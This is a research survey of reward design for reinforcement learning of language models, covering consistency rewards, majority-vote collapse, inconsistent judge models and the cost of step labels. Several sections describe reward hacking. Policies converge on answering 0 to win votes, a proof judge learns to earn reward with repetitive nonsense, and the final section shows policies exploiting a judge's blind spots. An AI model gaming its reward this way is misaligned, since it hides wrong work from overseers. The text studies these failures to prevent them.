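### Statements within one response

The most direct check compares statements in pairs. A language model reads two of them and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A response with 30 statements has 435 pairs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, use a check of this kind on dialogues in which a language model plays a person. The scorer is a separate general model, Llama-70B-Instruct, which compares each of the character's lines with every earlier one:

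$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the lines, and $J$ is 1 if two lines are consistent and 0 if they are not. Because of the minimum, a line counts as inconsistent if it conflicts with any earlier line. The model's verdicts matched human raters' in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of earlier lines, as it does with the number of steps in a long solution. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, independently, it will fail 17% of correct lines that are each compared with 19 earlier ones. A policy trained on this score would score higher by writing less or by repeating itself, since a repeated statement adds no new contradiction.

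Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, rate the reasoning as a whole instead. Their Dimension-level Reward Model is a weighted sum of three scores: coherence (0.7), relevance (0.2) and confidence (0.1). For coherence, a 70-billion-parameter reward model rates logical consistency, fluency and general quality together. For relevance, a smaller model estimates, among other things, whether the reasoning entails the answer. The confidence score uses the probabilities that the policy gave to its own tokens.

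The scores were tested by sampling several responses to each question in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgments, and keeping the response with the highest score. The table shows how often that response was correct.

| Policy | Random choice (%) | Confidence (%) | Relevance (%) | Coherence (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.2 | 65.4 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
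| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.5 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 85.7 |

The coherence score accounts for nearly all of the effect, but this is weak evidence about consistency itself. A reward model with nine times as many parameters as the policy may simply give the better answer a higher score, and that single score does not show whether the model detected a contradiction.

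Wang, Su and colleagues also used the combined score to pick the best and worst of 20 responses as training pairs for DPO, without checking any answers. They report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.8 points on MATH problems and 7.1 on predicting the results of code, and that it improved more with these pairs than with pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. However, the comparison favours the score, because they chose the correct and incorrect responses at random but took the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 20 for the scored pairs.

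### The reasoning and the final answer

A reward for correct answers does not directly train the policy to match its answer to its reasoning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, using a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and video as well as text. After supervised training, the model's reasoning and answer were consistent in 85.2% of its responses on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. GRPO with a reward for correct answers then raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.4% but lowered consistency to 81.3%.

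On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, consistency also fell, from 82.3% to 79.7%, but accuracy fell by half a point instead of rising. Human experts who read 50 responses from each set found declines in consistency of 6 and 4 points, or three and two responses. Consistency fell in all four measurements, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

In MMVU responses from another model trained with GRPO, Huang and colleagues found sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases, and flawed reasoning followed by a correct answer in 2.5%. When sound reasoning precedes a wrong answer, a reward for the answer alone makes that reasoning less probable.

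Their remedy, ACRE, has the policy test its own reasoning. The policy answers a multiple-choice question, a program shuffles the options, and the policy answers again, given its original reasoning. A program then compares the two answers with each other and with the stored correct answer. The rollout receives the full bonus only if both answers are correct.

On MMVU, the share of answers that stayed the same when the options were shuffled was 31.4% after supervised training, 49.8% after ordinary GRPO and 74.6% after ACRE. By this test, GRPO made reasoning and answers agree more often, whereas they agreed less often when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The two tests measure different things, because supervised reasoning often ends by naming a letter, such as C, which stands for another option after shuffling. ACRE may therefore partly teach the policy to name the content of an option instead of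 its letter. ACRE also raised consistency on MathVista to 87.5%, and its average accuracy was higher than GRPO's by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, use a counting rule. They cut the policy's reasoning off partway, add slight noise to the image, and let the policy finish the solution several times. If $N$ continuations give $|\mathcal{A}|$ different answers, the reward is

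$$r_{\text{con}} = c\,\frac{N - |\mathcal{A}|}{N},$$

where $c$ sets its weight. With $c = 1$, four continuations that all give the same answer earn 0.75, and four that give three different answers earn 0.25. The rollout also receives the usual reward for a correct answer.

The method assumes that sound reasoning always leads to one answer, while flawed reasoning leads to several. But flawed reasoning can also lead to a single answer. For example, a pupil who has already cancelled the sixes in 16/64 will get 1/4 every time. Because the formula doesn't measure correctness, a rollout that is consistently wrong earns the full consistency reward.

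The gains depended heavily on the training algorithm. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 7.7 points with RLOO, but by only 0.9 with GRPO. Question format is simpler to change and may matter more. When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained on multiple-choice geometry problems, accuracy rose by 5.6 points, compared with 12.0 when the policy had to produce the answer without options.

### Several answers to the same question

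A majority vote can score consistency without a judge or a stored answer. The policy answers a question several times, and a program counts the answers. Each rollout with the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Suppose each rollout earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise, and five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer while the other three are right. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so GRPO gives the wrong rollouts an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. The update makes the wrong answer more probable and more likely to win the next vote. If the five wrong rollouts had given five different answers, the three right ones would have won the vote, with an advantage of +1.29 against −0.77. The policy is right three times out of eight in both cases, but the reward favors the right answer only when the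 wrong rollouts disagree with each other.

Sampling more answers does not correct an error that most of them share. If a policy gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins 73% of majority votes among 9 rollouts and about 95% among 65. This may be one reason training with more rollouts per question can fail sooner. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), groups of 16 or more sped up the collapse of policies trained on majority votes and on several measures of their own certainty. Training on another such measure, self-certainty, stayed stable at every group size but improved the policy little.

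There is some reason to expect a model's factual errors to vary between attempts. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had the policy model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, attempt 2,500 problems and used a larger model to find the error in each failed solution. They then turned each false statement of fact into a separate question. In about two thirds of the failures, the policy had made a factual error in its reasoning but answered the separate question correctly. Only about one failure in nine came from a fact it did not know. Most of the policy's other attempts should contradict an error about a fact it usually knows, but they will probably repeat a falsehood it has learned.

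A majority vote that picks a wrong answer can also give many rollouts the correct reward. If three of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, those five correctly get a reward of 0. The paper introducing TTRL, a training method that uses majority votes, calls this a "lucky hit" and counts it in the method's favour. *From the Inside Out* (2026) disagrees and treats lucky hits as a major cause of premature convergence, because the policy learns to repeat itself whether or not it is right. In the paper's experiments, agreement between rollouts rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

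### How agreement collapses

This process can end with a model giving the same wrong answer to unrelated questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The working reaches the correct 68.4 grams for a question about preparing a sugar solution and the correct formula for a question about the top speed of a wheel. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

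The policy could still solve these problems, but its answers no longer followed from its reasoning. An exact checker would have caught this at once, and so would a judge that compared the answer with the reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that accuracy fell sharply during training under majority voting. Its own method instead compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it, and accuracy stayed stable on both. A tendency to answer 0 would also pass this test, but the policy would first have to develop it across different wordings.

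*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes improvement before the collapse as a known pattern. A majority-vote reward can therefore look safe in a short training run.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why the policy might settle on one answer for everything. A change that helps with a single problem raises agreement only on that problem, whereas a general bias towards 0 raises agreement on every problem, so the whole training set reinforces it. The same algorithm collapsed when trained on many problems but not when trained on few. Removing the shared direction from the model's output stopped the collapse, and restoring that direction brought it back.

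The same reasoning explains why majority votes can work for a time even when many are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares the updates from majority votes with those from verified answers over a whole batch of problems. The effects of the correct votes add up, while those of the wrong votes should largely cancel out unless a shared bias makes them push the policy in the same direction.

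The outcome for a single question may depend on small differences at the start. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) predicts before training which questions are still open and which the policy's initial preferences have already settled. In the example above, a policy that starts with five wrong answers in eight would need luck in the first few votes to end up with the right answer.

### Looking beyond the vote

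The policy's reasoning can provide evidence that a count of final answers leaves out. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, introduced CoVo, which measures how strongly each stage of a solution points to its own answer. The scorer is the policy itself, through the probabilities it assigns. For each intermediate state $s_i$ (the question and the steps so far) and each candidate answer $y$ from the group of rollouts, the distance is

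$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi\big(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j}\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The distance is small if the policy would readily give that answer at that point. A solution's consistency is the share of states at which its own answer is the closest candidate. Its volatility is the position of the last state at which another answer is closer, as a fraction of the total. If a solution has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is closer at states 0, 1 and 4, its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4.

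CoVo groups the rollouts by final answer and gives every rollout in a group the same reward. It represents each rollout as a vector whose length is the rollout's consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the sum of the group's vectors divided by the number of rollouts in the group, plus a separate bonus for unusual steps. A group's size does not raise its reward, so the three right rollouts in the earlier example could earn a higher reward than the five wrong ones if their reasoning led more steadily to their answer.

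Volatility has little effect on CoVo's main reward, which almost entirely measures consistency. A rollout's volatility changes only the angle of its arrow, not the length, so if all the rollouts in a group are equally volatile, the reward is just their average consistency. Even in the worst case, where half the arrows point one radian away from the rest, the sum is only 12% shorter.

In the sugar example, CoVo should mark down the first rollouts that jump to 0, because their working still points to 68.4 grams. Once every rollout answers 0, CoVo has no other candidate answer to compare and can no longer penalize the jump.

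Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three models on mathematics questions without stored answers. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2% with CoVo, 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with GRPO on correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2%, 51.0% and 51.8%, in the same order. These results show that self-generated rewards can match stored answers for a while. They don't show that CoVo is better than majority voting, because it solved only two more problems with Qwen and one more with Llama.

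Hu and colleagues use agreement to score individual steps. In their method, SSC-GRPO, the policy compares each step of a rollout with the reasoning of every other rollout in the group. It votes +1 if that reasoning entails the step, −1 if it contradicts the step, and 0 otherwise. Votes based on rollouts with a correct final answer have a weight of 0.8, and other votes have a weight of 0.2.

These weights can overturn a wrong majority. If all five wrong rollouts contain a false step that all three right ones contradict, a plain count for any one of the wrong rollouts gives four votes for the step, from the other four wrong rollouts, and three against, or +1. The weighted count is 4 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8, or −1.6. The method needs stored answers to set the weights, so it supplements rather than replaces an exact checker, adding information about steps to the checker's result for the answer.

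The effect on training is deliberately small. When a step scores one standard deviation above its rollout's average, a positive advantage grows by 5% and a negative one shrinks by 5%. No step's advantage changes by more than 20%, and its sign never changes, whereas FSPO, Li and Ng's method that uses outside evidence, can flip the sign. These limits reduce the harm from wrong verdicts, since the policy is an imperfect judge. Over 95% of its entailment votes matched GPT-4.1's labels, but only 71% to 76% of its contradiction votes did.

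SSC-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.7 to 3.5 points across seven benchmarks, depending on the model. The largest gain was on Qwen3-4B-Base, but 2.4 of its 3.5 points came from five more correct answers on one 30-problem test. Repeating the error analysis gave more direct evidence, with the share of all solutions containing a factual error that the policy could avoid when asked separately falling from 22.8% to 16.9%.

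*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the policy so that agreement among its answers indicates truth, rather than assuming that it already does. The method, Calibration with Semantic Reward, compares each rollout with the correct answer and with the other rollouts. One part of the reward favours correct answers. The other shapes the agreement among rollouts so that correct answers gain support and wrong ones do not benefit from a chance majority. A simple matching rule can compare short answers, and a language-model judge can compare answers that vary in wording. If the training works, a user can sample several answers to a new question and treat their agreement as a sign of confidence. Like SSC-GRPO, the method needs correct answers during training.

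### Turns of a conversation

When a language model plays a character, consistency can be a goal in its own right rather than a proxy for truth. Developers use simulated patients and students to train or test other systems, and these simulations tend to drift out of character. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns of counselling.

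The model received a written persona, and a judge scored its consistency in three ways. The judge compared each line with the earlier ones and checked each line against the persona. It also answered questions about the character from the conversation so far and compared these answers with answers taken from the persona. This last measure was less reliable, matching human ratings only 49.6% of the time in casual conversation.

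Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with PPO, using the share of lines that fit the persona as the reward after each turn. Training raised this share by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% in mental health dialogues and 20.6% in lessons. It also stayed high in longer conversations.

The training reward and these results use the same measure. Human raters read ten dialogues from the trained model and supported the improvement, but that is a small check. The judge itself seems adequate for the task. It agreed with people in 80% of cases on average, while people agreed with one another in 73%. (The paper's text gives lower averages than its tables, though the judge comes out ahead in both.)

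A policy could raise this reward by restating its persona in every line, and it could also become too rigid. For example, the judge may count it as an error when a patient feels somewhat better after ten sessions, even though this change does not contradict the persona in any harmful sense. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats identity as fixed and may penalize reasonable changes of mind.

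### Judges that contradict themselves

A judge model can give conflicting verdicts on the same text. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six language models whether responses broke any of 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each model judged responses against the whole list at once and against each rule separately. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the list, the verdict on the whole list should match the most severe verdict on any single rule.

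The judges' verdicts often changed when they were given more rules at once. In one case, a user asked whether it was safe to give melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the response recommended trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full list. Across the six judges, such conflicts occurred in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57.

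When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts, so they were not failing to combine their own findings. Instead, they interpreted each rule differently when other rules were present, nearly always more leniently. Requiring individual verdicts made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, with GRPO. The reward was the probability that its verdict on the full list of rules matched the most severe verdict the original model gave when judging each rule separately. On new cases, the rate of conflict fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. This came mainly from changes to the judge's verdicts on the full list, 36.4% of which changed, compared with 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. Rewriting the rules also helped, mainly by stating which ones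 take priority.

The trained judge is more consistent, but it may not be more accurate. If each rule has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, checking 57 rules separately will wrongly flag 68% of harmless responses. Such false alarms could explain part of the increase in conflict with longer lists, in which case the training would teach the judge to repeat them. Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with, and they note that training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid.

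They also did not train a policy with the more consistent judge. The problem could matter for a rubric grader that reads all its criteria at once. GRPO cancels leniency that is the same for every rollout, but these judges became more lenient about some rules than others, and that can change which rollout scores highest.

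## What the labels and the judging cost

A learned judge costs money to train, because it needs labelled examples, and to run, because it has to process every rollout during policy training. The labels come from four main sources.

| Source of labels | Main expense | Typical error | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hours of skilled reading | Annotators disagree or overlook faults | Any text a person can assess |
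| Sampled completions | Many generated solutions for each labelled one | A wrong step looks right because a later one repairs it | Problems with a known final answer |
| Other models | Several readings of each text | Models share blind spots | Any text, but most reliably the easy cases |
| Proof assistant | Writing every step in a formal language | A sound step fails for formal reasons | Mathematics with a formal statement |

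### Human labels

PRM800K, the set of step labels that OpenAI released in 2023, is still the standard example of human annotation. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) cites its roughly 800,000 labels to show how expensive such data is, although OpenAI did not publish the price. The labels cover about 75,000 solutions. OpenAI's researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and so had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, with a large reward model standing in for the labelers, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on random solutions. But the data probably contains fewer wrong steps that lead to a right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

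FActScore estimated in 2023 that human fact-checking costs $4 per response, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give this as their reason for not having people check their results. SAFE's developers put the cost of their automatic check at $0.19 per response in 2024. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 3,900 prompts with four rollouts each, so checking every response would have cost about $63,000 with people and about $3,000 with SAFE. SAFE's labels were not clearly worse than those of crowd workers. The two agreed on 72% of claims, and when SAFE's developers examined 100 of the disagreements, they found SAFE right in 76.

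The time needed to label proofs depends heavily on what the annotator has to decide. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of expert grading, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, 800,000 step labels would take 215,000 hours. Giving a single verdict on a whole proof is much faster. In *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four undergraduates labelled 864 proofs of competition problems as correct or incorrect in about 90 hours. That is about six minutes per proof, even though two people read each one and a third settled disagreements. Shao and colleagues do not report the cost of the mathematicians who scored proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2.

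The third reader is needed because human labels are noisy too. Two researchers who labelled the same factual claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of them. If both make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right about 87% of the time. Having a third person decide the disputed cases would raise the accuracy to nearly 96%, with an average of 2.2 readings per claim. The gain is smaller if people tend to make the same mistakes, as they probably do with a subtle gap in a proof.

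### Labels from sampled completions

Math-Shepherd labels steps by sampling completions from them, which replaces human hours with a lot of generated text. A solution with fifteen steps and eight completions per step needs 120 completions. Completions from later steps are shorter, so if all steps are equally long, labelling one solution takes about as much generated text as 56 full solutions.

Eight completions still give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the model samples $N$ completions, the standard error is

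$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is 0.18 for $p = 0.5$ and $N = 8$. If the true chances of success at two steps differ by 0.1, their labels will often come out in the wrong order. Halving the error takes four times as many completions, or 480 for the fifteen-step solution.

A second kind of noise remains however many completions the developer pays for. A model might recover from a wrong step one time in ten, and also succeed one time in ten from a correct step on a hard problem. The labels for these two steps follow the same distribution, so no number of samples can separate them. If one success is enough for a step to be labeled correct, using 32 completions instead of eight raises the chance of that label from 57% to 97% for both steps, which makes labeling more accurate for the correct step but less accurate for the wrong one.

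OmegaPRM, a method from 2024, reduces the number of completions by searching for the first error. It tests a step in the middle of the solution. If any completion from that step succeeds, it searches the later half next. Otherwise, it searches the earlier half. Fifteen steps need only four tests, which reduces the number of completions from 120 to 32. The saving depends on completions failing after an error and sometimes succeeding before it. If even one completion recovers from an error and reaches the correct answer, the search moves past that error.

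A proof has no final answer to compare with, so this method cannot label proofs at all.

### Model labels with human checks

A language model can check a proof for much less money than a person, but the developer then has to find out when to trust its verdicts. Yang and colleagues had people check a sample of proofs from each group, which they called a slice, instead of every proof. They defined a slice by the source of the problems, the model that wrote the proofs and the way they prompted it. Some prompts asked for a new proof, while others asked the model to reword a reference proof or fill in key steps that the researchers had removed.

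DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked a sample from each slice in three rounds. The team discarded the whole slice unless they agreed with the models on at least 75% of the proofs in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with average agreement of 94.3%.

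The human check was necessary because five matching verdicts were sometimes unreliable. People agreed with only half of the 18 verdicts in the worst slice, where DeepSeek-V3.1 had filled gaps in Olympiad proofs. But the check used small samples, and a high average can hide errors in the rarer label. In a slice of Olympiad proofs reworded by GPT-5-mini, people agreed with all 21 of the models' acceptances and disagreed with their only rejection. The slice passed with 95% agreement and supplied 75 proofs labelled "incorrect" to the training set.

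Yang and colleagues claim that this procedure reduced annotation effort more than twelvefold. They compare under 100 hours of checking with at least 1,200 hours to label all 20,904 training examples by hand, at an optimistic 50 hours per thousand, but that rate gives 1,045 hours. Also, only 15,076 of the examples needed the models' verdicts, since most of the others were reference solutions or deliberately worthless proofs. Labelling those 15,076 by hand would take about 750 hours at the optimistic rate and 1,500 at the undergraduates' rate. The procedure therefore reduced the effort by a factor of at least 7 or 15, depending on how carefully people would have labelled the examples.

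A smaller set of human labels produced a more accurate judge on one test and a less accurate one on another. OPC-R1-8B, a judge from an earlier project, started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as the judge of Yang and colleagues but learned from about 3,000 proofs that people had labelled. On the earlier project's test set, OPC-R1-8B was 82.0% accurate and the judge of Yang and colleagues 75.7%. On the test set of Yang and colleagues, which people had also labelled, OPC-R1-8B was 64.6% accurate and the other judge 76.8%. Each judge did better on the test that resembled its own training data. The larger, cheaper training set gave the higher average accuracy, but its size did not make up for a mismatch between the training data and the test.

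Shao and colleagues automated more of the work. At first, their verifier wrote several analyses of each proof to help human annotators find faults. Later, the following procedure produced the labels:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs $m$ checks of whether the fault is real, using the same kind of judgment as the meta-verifier. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
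3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that holds up, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

With $n = 8$, $m = 5$ and $k = 2$, for example, a proof needs between 8 and 48 model readings. Suppose five of the eight analyses find no errors, two give a score of 0.5, and one gives 0 for an error that the checks confirm. Only one valid analysis gives the lowest score, fewer than the two required, so the proof goes to an expert.

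Running more analyses helps most with faults that the verifier finds occasionally. If one analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a fault, eight analyses all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 all miss it 0.1% of the time. If the verifier never spots a kind of fault, a proof with that fault is labeled correct (1) whatever the number of analyses $n$, and the next verifier is trained to accept such proofs.

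Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no agreement rate. They also don't give their values for $n$, $m$ and $k$, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per label.

### Labels from a proof assistant

*LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, uses the proof assistant Lean to label ordinary written proofs. Lean is needed only to make the training data, and the trained judge takes plain mathematical English as input.

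Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorem statements that already had a formal version. For each theorem, a model (usually Claude Sonnet 5) wrote a proof in numbered steps, pairing each English sentence with a line of Lean. The model could not see whether its Lean lines worked, because it would have repaired its mistakes, and the researchers wanted those as examples of wrong steps. Lean then checked the lines in order. Steps before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones got "incorrect".

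Lean can also reject a line for faulty syntax even when the mathematics is fine, so a second model call used Lean's error message to identify what had gone wrong. It could try once to repair a syntax error, and the proof stayed in the set only if the repaired version passed. If all the lines passed, this call checked that the English and the Lean expressed the same mathematics.

The final set has 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 labelled steps. The pipeline uses no human annotation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give no price, but the project needed more than 30,000 calls to strong commercial models, given at least one call to write each proof and another to review it.

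To check the pipeline's labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read proofs without seeing how they were labelled. In a first audit, of proofs from before the final filtering, it disputed 1 of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. This asymmetry makes sense because a formal proof that passes is valid, whereas a line of Lean can fail for many reasons unrelated to the English sentence beside it.

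A second audit looked at 30 failing steps from each of six error types. Four types concerned the formal version, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction. Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of these steps sound, and the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was one of these types. They kept the proofs whose first failure was one of the other two types, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities. These were the most common mathematical errors, and Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 steps sound in each. If that rate held for all 4,264 incorrect proofs, the first step labeled incorrect would be sound in about 1,850 of them, and some later steps in those proofs would also be mislabeled. Opus 5 may have missed some unjustified steps, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree that most of the steps it judged sound are correct steps whose Lean version failed.

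They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on these labels with GRPO. For a proof that contains an error, the reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,y,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the judge marks correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect, and $y$ is 1 if its overall verdict is right. If the last two of six steps are incorrect and the judge flags only the last, it earns $0.7 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. Accepting every step earns 0, and rejecting every step earns 0.3. For a correct proof, the judge earns the first 0.7 only if it accepts every step.

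For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K. The table gives percentages, but each column measures something different. The LeanPRM-Bench column gives the share of 200 proofs, held out from the new data, in which the judge labels every step correctly. IMO-GradingBench contains proofs of Olympiad problems with human grades. The Hard2Verify column gives the judge's average accuracy on correct and faulty solutions, not the F1 for finding the first error.

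| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

The new labels gave better results on four of the five benchmarks. The 14-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the weakest evidence, because that benchmark comes from the same pipeline as the labels and follows the same conventions. One of its proofs stops before reaching its conclusion, and the step labelled incorrect is a harmless definition that comes last. Four commercial models accepted it. The leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench are more convincing, because experts labelled both benchmarks.

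Training on PRM800K gave the higher score on ProcessBench, by 8.1 points. ProcessBench contains short solutions much like those in PRM800K, and it counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas Lean rejects any line that does not follow from what comes before. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in strictness explains most of the gap, but they have not tested it. Lean's strictness may also have helped their model on Hard2Verify, where experts also failed steps that lacked enough justification.

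"Equal training" here means 500 updates on 64 proofs or solutions each, for 32,000 in total. That is 3.12 passes through LeanPRM but 0.45 of a pass through PRM800K, so the PRM800K judge saw less than half of its data. More training might not have helped it much, because its accuracy on held-out PRM800K solutions changed little over the second half of the run. The cause of the gains is more uncertain. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a final answer, while LeanPRM contains proofs, and nobody trained a judge on the LeanPRM proofs with labels from a language model. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gains came from Lean's labels and how much came from training on proofs.

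The practical benefit is still small. Choosing among 16 proofs for each Olympiad problem, the LeanPRM judge picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K judge and 32.4% for a random choice.

### The price of running a judge

Developers can collect labels once, but they have to run the judge at every training step. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response. At that speed, checking the roughly 15,700 rollouts of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues one after another would have taken about three weeks. Their version of VeriScore takes under five seconds per response. It extracts claims from all the sentences at once, runs the web searches in parallel and then checks all the claims together.

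Most of this speed comes from using more hardware. The original VeriScore runs on one H100 data-centre GPU, while the fast version used 32 to serve eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the policy and generating its rollouts took another 40, so fact-checking used 44% of the 72 GPUs.

The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues takes less work to compute because the verifier reads the whole response once instead of checking each claim. In their set-up, VeriScore reads four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, so a response with 30 claims involves about 31,000 tokens of evidence. The binary reward uses eight passages of 512 tokens for the whole response, or about 4,100 tokens. They report that, with four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s, the binary reward processes two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time, depending on length. Collecting the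 web pages before training also saves time.

A judge can be cheap if its task is simple. While training their proof judge, Yang and colleagues noticed that it sometimes wrote repetitive nonsense and still reached the right verdict, which earned it the full reward. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 read each analysis and withhold the reward if it found such nonsense. The check cost about $0.50 per training step, or roughly a tenth of a cent per analysis, and $200 for the main run. It also slowed training by about 20%, even though most of the checking ran in parallel with other work.

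Judges that reason at length before scoring are at the high end of the range for compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used such judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The policy could write up to 2,048 tokens per response, and the judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about it. Training the policy took 32 A100 GPUs, an older model than the H100, and running the judge took another 32. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours.

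That GPU time, spread over at least 1.2 million rollouts, comes to at most 11 GPU-seconds per score. If an A100 costs an illustrative $2 an hour, each score costs less than a cent. People charge $4 to fact-check a response, which is a different task, but at that price the same number of rollouts would cost nearly $5 million.

Based on the times that Liu, Yu and colleagues report, the two stages of training a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours in total. By that estimate, judging during one policy run took 2.5 to 5 times as much computation as training the judge. This excludes the computation that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, used to write labels for about 164,000 examples, which they don't report.

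The number of judgments also depends on whether the judge scores rollouts separately or compares them in pairs. Scoring eight rollouts separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly used separate scores for this reason.

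## How a policy comes to exploit its judge

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rollouts more probable, so it also reinforces whatever the judge wrongly rewards, such as a confident ending to a wrong proof. The policy only has to sample a few responses that the judge overrates, and it can do so without any intent to exploit the judge or any information about it.

On hard tasks, a large share of the responses a judge rewards can be wrong. Suppose a policy solves 10% of the problems, and the judge passes 95% of correct rollouts and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 rollouts, the judge passes 95 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 51% of the rewarded rollouts are correct. With the same judge, that share is 90% for a policy that solves half the problems and 9% for one that solves 1%.

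The effect of further training depends on whether the judge's mistakes share a pattern. Suppose 10 of the 90 wrong rollouts that passed contain a stock phrase that the judge always accepts as evidence of rigour, and the judge passes 9% of the other wrong rollouts. As a simplification, assume each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of rollout by its pass rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

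| Round | Correct (%) | Wrong, with the phrase (%) | Passed by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 51 | 5 | 58.1 |
| 4 | 89 | 11 | 95.5 |
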